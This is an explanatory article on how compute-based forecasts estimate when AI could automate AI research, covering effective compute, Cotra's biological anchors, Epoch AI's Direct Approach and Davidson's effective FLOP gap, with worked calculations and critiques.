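# How uncertain are estimates of the compute needed to automate AI research, and how much of that range is reachable by 2030?

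## How a compute-based forecast of automated AI research works

A compute-based forecast of automated AI research estimates when AI systems will be able to do the research and engineering work of an AI developer without human researchers. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then when developers will be able to use that much in a single training run. Nobody knows the requirement precisely, so the forecaster expresses it as a probability distribution, and the forecast gives a probability of automation for each year.

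Forecasters single out AI research because automating it could speed up AI progress. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems able to do all of this work might improve AI software faster and faster even if the stock of computer chips stayed the same.

Compute-based forecasting is older than modern AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second in a human brain to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict it by the late 2020s. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) focused on the computation needed to train a model, which is usually far more than it takes to run one for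 a second. Most later work builds on this draft report. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added the effects of partial automation on the pace of research and on economic growth, which funds larger training runs. *GATE* (2025), a similar model from the research organisation Epoch AI, also simulates consumption, investment and the division of compute between training models and running them.

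### From FLOP to effective compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Numbers this large are easier to compare by counting factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs). Six OOMs is a factor of a million. Davidson estimates that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, a difference of about 2.5 OOMs.

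A training run's physical compute is the number of FLOP its chips perform. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho explains the idea with a graph that shows a rising line of capability against training compute. An innovation shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

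Effective compute is measured relative to the algorithms of a chosen year, called the reference algorithms. For example, if algorithms have become ten times more efficient since 2020, one FLOP today is equivalent to ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A compute requirement therefore needs to include the reference year, as in "10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms" rather than just "10^36 FLOP".

Here is the conversion with invented but reasonable numbers. A developer finishes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP three years after the reference year. Algorithms have improved by a factor of 3 a year, close to the three published estimates that the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares. Over three years that is a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the run is equivalent to 27 × 5 × 10^26, or about 1.35 × 10^28 FLOP with reference algorithms. In base-10 logarithms, the multiplication becomes an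 addition: 26.7 + 1.4 = 28.1. Ho's own best guess is higher, about a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, which would make the same run equivalent to 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

The conversion also applies to compute requirements. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is equivalent to about 4 × 10^34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Forecasts with different reference years need this adjustment before they can be compared. The conversion is accurate only if the efficiency gain is the same for small and large training runs, which is doubtful for some of the most important innovations.

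### The formula

Let R be the base-10 logarithm of the training compute that would suffice for some stated capability, with reference algorithms. R is uncertain, and the forecaster's beliefs about it are the requirement distribution. Let C(t) be the physical compute of the largest training run in year t, and G(t) the algorithmic gain, in OOMs, accumulated since the reference year. Then

E(t) = log₁₀ C(t) + G(t)

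is the effective compute available in year t, also in OOMs, and

P(crossed by year t) = P(R ≤ E(t)).

The probability that the requirement has been met by year t is the share of the requirement distribution below E(t). This share, called the reachable mass, grows as E(t) rises over time.

Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on requirements below 10^28 FLOP, 15% between 10^28 and 10^30, 25% between 10^30 and 10^32, and 40% on higher finite values. The last 10% goes on the possibility that no amount of compute would do it. With E(t) at 28 the formula gives 10%. At 30 it gives 25%, and at 32 it gives 50%. However far the marker moves, the answer never passes 90%. (If E(t) has already reached 28 and nothing has happened, the forecaster has to take back that first 10%, which is a separate step.)

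Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* presents the same calculation differently. It describes Cotra's model as a set of falling lines for the compute requirements, which better algorithms reduce each year, and a rising line for the FLOP used in the largest training run. Automation becomes possible where they meet. This moves G(t) to the other side of the inequality: R − G(t) ≤ log₁₀ C(t). Either version works if the forecaster counts the algorithmic gain only once. Restating a requirement for this year's algorithms and then comparing it with effective compute measured from 2020 counts the gain twice. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, double-counting six years of gains produces an error of nearly 3 OOMs.

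The formula has three inputs: the compute requirement, the hardware and spending that determine physical compute, and the algorithms. Davidson writes effective compute as software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars, so the growth rates of these three factors, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, add. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumes that from 2025 onward the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2 to 3 years. These rates add up to 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.12, or about 0.4 OOMs a year.

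More recent forecasts assume much faster growth. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Thomas Kwa starts from software efficiency growing 5 times a year and compute growing 2.6 times a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of 13 times, or 1.1 OOMs, a year. Two forecasts with the same compute requirement can therefore differ by about six years, since a distance of 4 OOMs takes about ten years at Cotra's pace and a little over three and a half at Kwa's.

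E(t) is also uncertain, so forecasters usually run a simulation. They draw a requirement and a path for effective compute, check whether the path has reached the requirement by year t, and repeat this many times. They then report the share of draws in which it has. Davidson ran 10,000 draws. The requirement and the path need not be drawn independently. Cotra, for example, lets the ceiling on algorithmic progress depend on which account of the requirement is true.

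If AI systems take over part of AI research before they can do all of it, algorithms improve faster and E(t) grows faster. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI takes about 12 years to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% if human investment alone drives progress, but about 5 years if the partly capable systems help. The formula still holds, but E(t) has to be simulated to account for this feedback.

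### Which threshold

R always belongs to some particular capability, and forecasters have chosen quite different ones.

Cotra's forecast is about a "transformative model". In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described looking at the computation needed to train one model that would bring about a transformative change if many copies of it were at work everywhere. "Transformative" means having an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, and the definition doesn't mention AI research. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a lay summary of her report, applies her forecast to something closer to automated AI research, namely AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

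Davidson measures automation by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, and his endpoint is 100%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary workflow changes and could finish them within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the people. He regards this endpoint as a higher bar than Cotra's and sets its training requirement 1 OOM above hers. He measures tasks in software and hardware R&D separately, and expects them to need slightly less compute than the rest of the economy. Hardware R&D includes designing chips, so even this narrower measure covers more than the work of an AI developer.

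Eth and Davidson use the term AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA) for AI that could stand in for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project describes two systems. An Automated Coder can replace a developer's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has the "research taste" of the best human researcher, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

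| Forecast | Threshold | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative model | Match the impact of the Industrial Revolution, with many copies running |
| Davidson | 100% of tasks (whole economy, or R&D only) | Perform every cognitive task in the category, with enough copies to replace the people |
| Eth and Davidson | ASARA | Stand in for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company |
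| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Do all of a developer's coding on 5% of its compute |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best researcher's taste on 1% of the compute, and also qualify as an Automated Coder |
| METR | 99% automation | Do 99% of the tasks in AI R&D |

Each row has its own R, so a probability for one row does not apply to another. Sometimes the definitions fix the order of two probabilities. Every Superhuman AI Researcher is also an Automated Coder, so within one model the probability of an Automated Coder must be at least as high. The size of the difference depends on how much harder research taste is to train than coding, which the definitions don't specify. For other pairs, the definitions don't fix the order either. A developer might automate all its coding while the wider economy changes little, which would meet the AI Futures Project's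 coding threshold but fall well short of Cotra's.

Small differences in wording can be worth a great deal of compute. Kwa's model shows this neatly, since it ties the automated share of AI research to effective compute by an explicit curve. Write X for effective compute and H for the level at which AI can do half the tasks. The automated share is then

f = 1 / (1 + (H/X)^v),

where v sets how quickly extra capability turns into extra automation. Kwa lets 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2. Solving for f = 99% gives X = H × 99^(1/v), so the distance from half the tasks to 99% of them is anywhere from 3 to 8.4 OOMs. Going on from 99% to 99.9% costs a further 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs. Full automation never arrives on this curve, which Kwa chose deliberately as a conservative assumption. Davidson, with a different method and different endpoints, puts the distance from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks at about 4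 OOMs and thinks anything from 1 to 8 plausible. A reader who takes "most AI research" and "all AI research" as near enough the same thing may have shifted the forecast by several years.

The compute budgets in the table also limit what counts as reaching a milestone. An AI that could do all of a developer's coding but needed half the company's chips would not count as an Automated Coder, so a forecast for that milestone depends partly on how much compute the AI will need to run.

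### The assumption underneath

Everything so far assumes that some amount of compute would be enough. Davidson assumes that if experts in 2020 had been given a very large quantity of compute, and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run, they could have trained AI able to do all cognitive tasks. Better algorithms since then only reduce the quantity needed. On this view, improving and scaling up the current kind of machine learning would produce such AI without a new paradigm.

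Decent evidence supports some version of this. Epoch AI points out in its guide that many current methods are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had the compute to run them at scale, and that performance has risen with compute in a regular way. Training one enormous model is also one of the crudest routes to automation, so the compute it requires may be a rough upper bound, and automation would come sooner if researchers found a cleverer method.

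Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements, where a new system does what an old one did with less computing power, from capability improvements, where it does something the old one could not do at all. Effective compute has to express both as a multiple of the compute used with older methods. Capability improvements are hard to convert because forecasters must guess how much compute the older methods would have needed to match them. Nobody has tested 2020 methods at 10^30 FLOP, and possibly no amount of compute would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, in his comments on the AI Futures Project's model, names continual learning on the job and learning from little data as plausible limits of present systems, though he doubts that automating AI research requires overcoming either. A forecaster who worries about such limits can give more weight to the possibility that no amount would be enough.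 Choosing a recent reference year also helps, because fewer years of improvement then need converting.

Even if the assumption holds, the formula leaves out the supply of training data and practice environments. It counts only the compute for the largest training run, although developers also need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. It also treats a FLOP of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data, as equivalent to a FLOP of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

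## Requirement estimates anchored in brains and evolution

When Cotra estimated R in 2020, no AI system was anywhere near her threshold, and the human brain was the only working example of general intelligence. So she asked how much computation it takes to run a brain, or took to produce one, and used the answers as starting points for estimating the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She calls these starting points biological anchors. There are six, because "the computation that produced a brain" can mean anything from one childhood to the whole history of animal life, and her medians for them range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

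Three of the anchors treat the future model as an ordinary neural network that runs on somewhat more computation than a brain. She gives them a combined probability of 65%. They differ only in how much data the network must process for each piece of feedback it learns from.

### From a brain to a training run

For the neural-network anchors Cotra uses the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

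F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words of text. P is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, where a data point is one piece of feedback it can learn from. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that go into each data point.

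The estimate of F starts with the brain. Joe Carlsmith, in a report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's FLOP per second. In one, he estimated the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. By his figures, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She adds 1 OOM because the network designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain, which gives F = 10^16.

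To get from F to P, she estimates how many FLOP a network performs per parameter per second. Typical designs perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 such passes a second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react.) Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, so P is about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

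The number of data points comes from a scaling law, an empirical rule for how much data a network needs as it grows. In this law, a network with P parameters needs K × P^α data points. Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. In an example about learning video games, she sets K at 1,700. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

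Here is the whole calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, where each data point typically takes 8.8 hours of experience:

| Step | Multiply by | OOMs added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's FLOP per second | 10^15 | 15 | 15 |
| Allowance for less efficient design | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Number of data points | 6.5 × 10^14 | 14.8 | 30.8 |
| Seconds of experience per data point | 3.2 × 10^4 | 4.5 | 35.3 |

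The result is 2 × 10^35 FLOP, 0.8 OOMs above Cotra's median of 3 × 10^34 for this anchor. She multiplies probability distributions rather than single values, and the constants in her video game example are probably slightly above the middle of those distributions, since they also give a result about an OOM above her median for the genome anchor. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, working from memory, splits her overall median of about 10^35 into 16 OOMs for F, 5 for the horizon and 14 for the data points.

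The training requirement is more sensitive to the brain estimate than to some of the other inputs. An error of 1 OOM in the brain's FLOP per second shifts the requirement by 1.8 OOMs, because a larger F also means a larger P, which needs more data. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP per second, the requirement falls by 3.6 OOMs.

The exponent α matters because a transformative model would be much larger than the models researchers used to measure it. Commenting on nostalgebraist's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton pointed out that newer experiments suggested data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α 1. For a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, that raises the requirement by a factor of 100,000^0.2, or 10. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* took the post's argument to allow any exponent from 0.3 to 1.6,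 though the post still considered 1 more likely than not. Across that range, the requirement for the same model would vary by 6.5 OOMs.

### Effective horizon length

H is the input Cotra is least sure of. Epoch AI defines it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, H might be the length of the sentence. For a model that learns to run a company, H might be much larger, because the results of a decision could take years to show.

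Cotra considers horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and divides them into three ranges of 3 OOMs each. The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium from 1,000 to a million, and the long from a million to a billion. (Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, evidently a slip, since the one-year median she gives for it requires a start at a million seconds.) Within each range, she treats every factor of ten as equally likely. Median training compute is 10^31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3 × 10^34 for the medium and 10^38 for the long.

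Those three numbers differ only in H. Epoch AI reports 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long. The typical short horizon (32 seconds) and long horizon (one year) are 6 OOMs apart, so the true medians are probably near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37, and the two accounts rounded them in opposite directions.

The case for a long horizon rests on how slowly networks learn. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples, and it needs far more experience than a person does. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while a professional player trains for a few. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that researchers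 are unlikely to design such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar to animals, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to see which of two models learns better, H is also months or years.

She also gives reasons why H could be much shorter. People can immediately reward behaviour that they expect to help later, as parents do with homework. A long decision may break down into short reasoning steps that a model can learn one at a time. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. The part of a task that takes a long time to learn may be small. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

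One of Cotra's toy models shows how much depends on that last possibility. Suppose a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills that take ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. Nobody knows what q should be, and the average horizon is 4.4 years if q = 0.2 but 15 minutes if q = 0.8, a difference of more than 5 OOMs.

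According to the Cold Takes summary, technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought Cotra assumed horizons that were too long. Their objection is reasonable for automating AI research in particular. Even if a scientist's work gave only one useful signal per working year, the horizon would be 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds, close to the bottom of the long range. Much of AI research gives feedback far sooner, since code runs or crashes and a small experiment can finish in a day. The reasons for a very long horizon apply better to replacing any worker anywhere, which is closer to what Cotra was forecasting.

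Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He considers the seconds-long anchor refuted because AI systems, according to METR, already complete tasks that take people hours and still are not general intelligence. This mixes up two quantities. METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can finish, while H is how much experience it takes to produce one training signal. A model could learn from signals a few seconds apart and still finish a task that takes a day. If anything, success on long tasks after mostly short-horizon training would be evidence that such training can teach much of what long tasks require.

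### A childhood, a genome and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor bases the compute requirement on the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, from birth to about age 32, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra doesn't believe AI could match this, because existing models needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, and because babies may be born with knowledge from evolution. She adds 3 orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily", to get a median of 10^27 FLOP.

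This implies a sizeable chance that a training run from 2019 would have been enough. Cotra reasons that, if so, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She therefore removes all probability below 10^23 FLOP, about what AlphaStar used, and part of the probability between 10^23 and 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median to 10^28. The short-horizon anchor loses about 10%, and the others lose very little.

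The genome anchor returns to the formula but bases P, the number of parameters, on the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Evolution found the brain by searching through these compact descriptions of brains, and if researchers could search in the same way, a model might need only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra is sceptical that anyone could quickly design such a network, because it would perform over ten million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with at most about a thousand for ordinary networks. She also has some evidence against the idea. A mouse's genome is about as big as ours, so by the same reasoning a mouse-sized model that learns new video games as quickly as people do should have cost only a few million dollars to train in 2020, but nobody had made one. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guess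 at how much of a model's learning has to be long-horizon.

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago. Cotra rounds that to 10^16 seconds. She estimates the computation going on at any moment from nematodes, tiny worms that number about 10^21, and assumes that each performs 10^4 FLOP per second. The total is 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP. Alexander gives 10^45, which differs from the figure in Cotra's report.

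### The weights

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons in its guide. The figures in the table are the report's own.

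Cotra assigned the weights by judgement, starting with the anchor that requires the most compute. She is 90% confident that the amount of computation evolution performed, or less, would be enough. AlphaStar learned a complex strategy game with less computation in its whole training run than evolution performed in a second. Evolution was also inefficient, because its populations were far larger than the search required and luck often decided which animals survived. She could accept 75% here but sees no good argument for 50% or less. She then gives 80% to the long horizon or an anchor that requires less compute, because the long-horizon anchor assumes a network that uses somewhat more computation than a brain and makes fairly standard or cautious assumptions about everything else. She says the choice below that level depends on intuitions that differ from person to person. She gives the medium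 horizon the most weight because she expects shortcuts for long-horizon learning to reduce the compute needed by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, but probably not 5 or 6.

### Why the combined curve is so wide

Cotra's distribution reflects uncertainty about which anchor is right and about the inputs to each one, such as the brain's FLOP per second or the exponent α. Better neuroscience could reduce the uncertainty within each anchor, but it wouldn't reveal whether training needs feedback every minute or every year.

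The uncertainty between anchors is the larger of the two unless each anchor is very wide itself. Take the medians in the table as the centres of the six anchors, leave out the last row, and the weighted standard deviation of the centres is about 3.5 OOMs. If each anchor also has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs around its centre, the squares add, and the total is √(3.5² + 2²), or about 4 OOMs. Perfect knowledge of every input within the anchors would only bring 4 back down to 3.5. (Two OOMs is generous to the method. For the lifetime and evolution anchors Cotra uses a spread of about 5.)

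Combining anchors in this way keeps the distribution wide, because at most one anchor is right and each keeps its own place on the scale, whereas averaging repeated measurements of the same thing gives a more precise estimate because the errors partly cancel. The combined distribution can also have separate humps. Two equally weighted bell curves show them when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and most neighbouring anchors are 2.5 to 3.5 OOMs apart. The humps would be obvious if each anchor had a standard deviation of 1 OOM, and would mostly merge at 2 OOMs. Where there are humps, the chance of success rises quickly as effective compute passes through an anchor and slowly between anchors.

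In proposing a different method, Epoch AI criticises Cotra's model for having so many free variables that its range of requirements is very broad. This is a fair criticism of the curve's usefulness, but narrowing the curve would require a reason to rule out anchors.

### Does a brain's computation constrain AI training?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the approach. According to Alexander, he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and people could by 1920, but the change wasn't a steady improvement in the efficiency of 1900 methods.

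There are good reasons to distrust the anchors. F measures what brain cells do when they run the brain's algorithm. Gradient descent on an artificial network is a different process with its own compute requirements, and no known law connects the two. A brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods might be much less capable than a brain, or a much smaller network might be enough. K and α also come from 2020 networks and could be different for another design.

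Cotra offers a rough consistency check. Her framework implies that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought wasn't obviously wrong. The test is weak because there is no good way to compare GPT-3 with a bee. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Cold Takes summary, makes a more modest claim for the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the weaknesses people have raised and still finds the method useful. If comparisons with the brain are used only to judge which amounts of compute would be surprisingly small or surprisingly large, the exact amount of compute needed to match a synapse matters less.

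Alexander argues that no new paradigm had arrived by 2026 and that the scaling laws had mostly held. He blames the report's late dates mainly on its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Critics answer that models that spend more computation on reasoning before they reply, an approach that took off in 2024, are the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander grants that these models changed the trend but considers the effect too small to matter on a scale of a dozen orders of magnitude. He is probably right about the size, but the method still has a weakness, because a requirement stated only in training compute leaves out gains from using more compute when the model runs.

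### Could anyone rerun evolution for 10^41 FLOP?

The evolution anchor's figure of 10^41 covers only the computation done by neurons. Rerunning evolution would also require computing the environment those neurons respond to. This weakens the case for treating the anchor as a ceiling, which some people do because they think repeating evolution with the same amount of computation should produce intelligence. Cotra expects that running a training environment will generally take much less compute than running the model, which is reasonable for text or a simple game but much less obvious for a planet full of animals.

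The size of the error depends on how detailed the simulated environment has to be. Cotra estimates 10^25 FLOP per second for all neurons together. Allocating the same amount to the environment would double the total, adding only 0.3 OOMs. It would provide 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each of the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, which might be enough for a decent physics simulation. Divided among 10^21 worms, however, the same budget gives each worm 10^4 FLOP per second for its entire surroundings. Giving each worm 10^11 FLOP per second instead would raise the total over evolutionary history to about 10^48 FLOP.

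Other corrections would lower the estimate, since a designed search could use smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. Cotra knew of these savings and left them out, partly to make up for things she might have undercounted, such as the chemistry inside early animals with very few neurons. So 10^41 is not a reliable upper bound. This hardly affects the chance of automation in the near future, because anchors of 10^41 and 10^48 are both far out of reach.

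### Do the extreme anchors cancel out?

Alexander's main defence is that the strange anchors make little difference. He argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that the model's estimates barely change if you keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days.

A simplified version of the mixture is enough to check this. It gives each anchor a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude around the report's median for that anchor, and always reserves 10% of the probability for "more than any anchor".

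| Anchors kept | Overall median | Share below 10^28 | Share below 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 10^34.9 | 4% | 11% |
| All but lifetime and evolution | 10^34.5 | 2% | 8% |
| Medium horizon only | 10^34.8 | under 0.1% | 1% |

Alexander is right about the median, which moves by less than half an order of magnitude, but wrong about the low end. With only the medium horizon left, the probability below 10^30 falls by a factor of about ten. The evolution anchor can balance the lifetime anchor in an average, but it can't restore the probability at 10^28. Estimating the chance that a fairly small amount of compute will be enough therefore requires judging how plausible the anchors that give low estimates are.

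One reply to Alexander is that it shouldn't reassure anyone if the extremes cancel out. If an economist's forecast for next year included a small chance of total collapse and a small chance of unprecedented growth, both without good reason, the two might still leave a sensible number in the middle, but most people would start to doubt that number too. On this view, a method that estimates the compute needed for AI by counting nematodes is too far removed from its subject, and the anchors in the middle deserve the same suspicion.

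This argument is right that the cancellation is no evidence for the medium horizon. It is less convincing as a reason to discard that anchor, which is derived from the brain estimate, the scaling law and H, not from nematodes, and has to be judged on those inputs. The low end of the distribution depends most on the weight given to the short horizon. In the simplified mixture, moving 10 percentage points of weight from the long horizon to the short one raises the share below 10^30 from 11% to 14%.

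## Requirement estimates anchored in present AI systems

Within a few years of Cotra's report, language models were writing usable code, and forecasters began to estimate R, the compute requirement, from existing models. They take a system whose training compute they roughly know, judge how far it falls short of the threshold, and convert that shortfall into orders of magnitude of effective compute. One method measures the shortfall by how much of a model's writing a judge must read to tell that a model wrote it. Others use the share of tasks a model can automate, or the length of the tasks it can finish.

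### Writing that passes for a scientist's

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach in 2023, and Epoch AI built a forecasting model on it. It begins with a scaling law for language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss L measures how badly it predicts. The law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because human writing isn't fully predictable. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. Epoch AI's central values are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

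The excess loss also determines how easily a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the model and the person each are to write any given text, gains an average amount of evidence per token equal to the excess loss. If the excess loss halves, the judge needs twice as much text. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, and Epoch AI calls this multiple the slowdown factor. A poll of its staff put the median at 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290.

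The forecaster then chooses how much text the model must produce before a human expert can reliably tell that a model wrote it. Epoch AI's 80% interval is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It chose this range with scientific papers in mind, which average about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI reasons that AI able to produce scientific work that experts can't distinguish from human work would probably transform the economy.

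The central calculation uses the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale, about 21,000 tokens, and a slowdown factor of 53, so an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. If "reliably" means odds of 9 to 1, the judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, so the excess loss must fall to 2.2/400, or 0.0055 per token. Under the scaling law, the model that reaches this loss with the least compute has about 9 × 10^14 parameters and is trained on 2 × 10^18 tokens of text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the requirement is about 10^34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

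This answer is very sensitive to its inputs. Because the exponents α and β are small, reducing the excess loss tenfold takes about 6.5 (1/0.34 + 1/0.28) more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. A tenfold change in either the length of text or the slowdown factor therefore moves the requirement by about 6.5 OOMs. Epoch AI's ranges for those two inputs alone imply a standard deviation of about 7 OOMs, compared with about 4 for the simplified mixture of Cotra's anchors. Lowering β from 0.28 to 0.23, one standard deviation in Epoch AI's distribution, adds another 4 OOMs to the requirement.

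Raising the slowdown factor from 53 to 290 cuts the compute requirement by nearly 5 orders of magnitude because a slower judge is easier to fool, even though the model's research would be no better.

### Why the Direct Approach gives a soft upper bound

Imitation is an inefficient way to automate research because a model that passes as human has to reproduce everything about how scientists write, including habits that contribute nothing to the science. Developers may find a training method that produces good reasoning with less compute, so Epoch AI treats the estimate as an upper bound. The bound is soft because it holds only for given values of the uncertain inputs. The scaling law also comes from models trained on internet text, not scientific text. And a model could fool a judge without being able to make discoveries, since a judge who only reads a paper can't check whether the experiments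 in it would work.

Epoch AI thinks the bound is probably no more than a few OOMs too high if language models of the current kind remain dominant. To correct for this, it multiplies each requirement's distance in OOMs from 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^34 FLOP, which is 9 OOMs above that point, becomes 10^31.4. The correction takes 4 OOMs off a requirement of 10^39 but less than 1 off a requirement of 10^28. The 5/7 factor is based on Epoch AI's judgment of how far off the bound is, not on a measurement.

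Barnett makes a similar correction by hand in his own distribution. It is centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs, so about two-thirds of it lies between 10^29 and 10^35. One critic thought even this too high and suggested about 4 OOMs above GPT-4, or 10^29, since researchers would surely move on to something better than imitation. Barnett replied that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like 3 OOMs of effective compute than 2. On that scale, 10^32 is only 2.3 such steps beyond GPT-4, but the reply doesn't show how many steps are needed.

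### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap as the difference in effective compute between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. He considers 5% too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for it, and 50% too high because AI would already be changing the economy enormously by then.

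His central estimate is that 20% automation takes 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less compute than full automation, and that 1% automation takes another 2 OOMs less. He drew on how capabilities change with model size in different domains and how animal behaviour changes with brain size, and he describes the evidence as weak. His model's median requirement for full automation is about 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which puts 20% automation at about 10^32 and 1% at about 10^30.

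The method still depends on Cotra's anchors for its 10^36 estimate, and Davidson connects it to present systems only loosely. He estimated that the AI market in 2023 was worth $10 billion to $100 billion a year, while automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion to GDP, so AI could probably automate less than 1%. This also limits the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate 100%. If automating 100% takes only 3 orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run, and today's AI can't automate 20%, the gap must be smaller than 3 orders of magnitude. Removing combinations that break this limit lowers the median gap in his simulation to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

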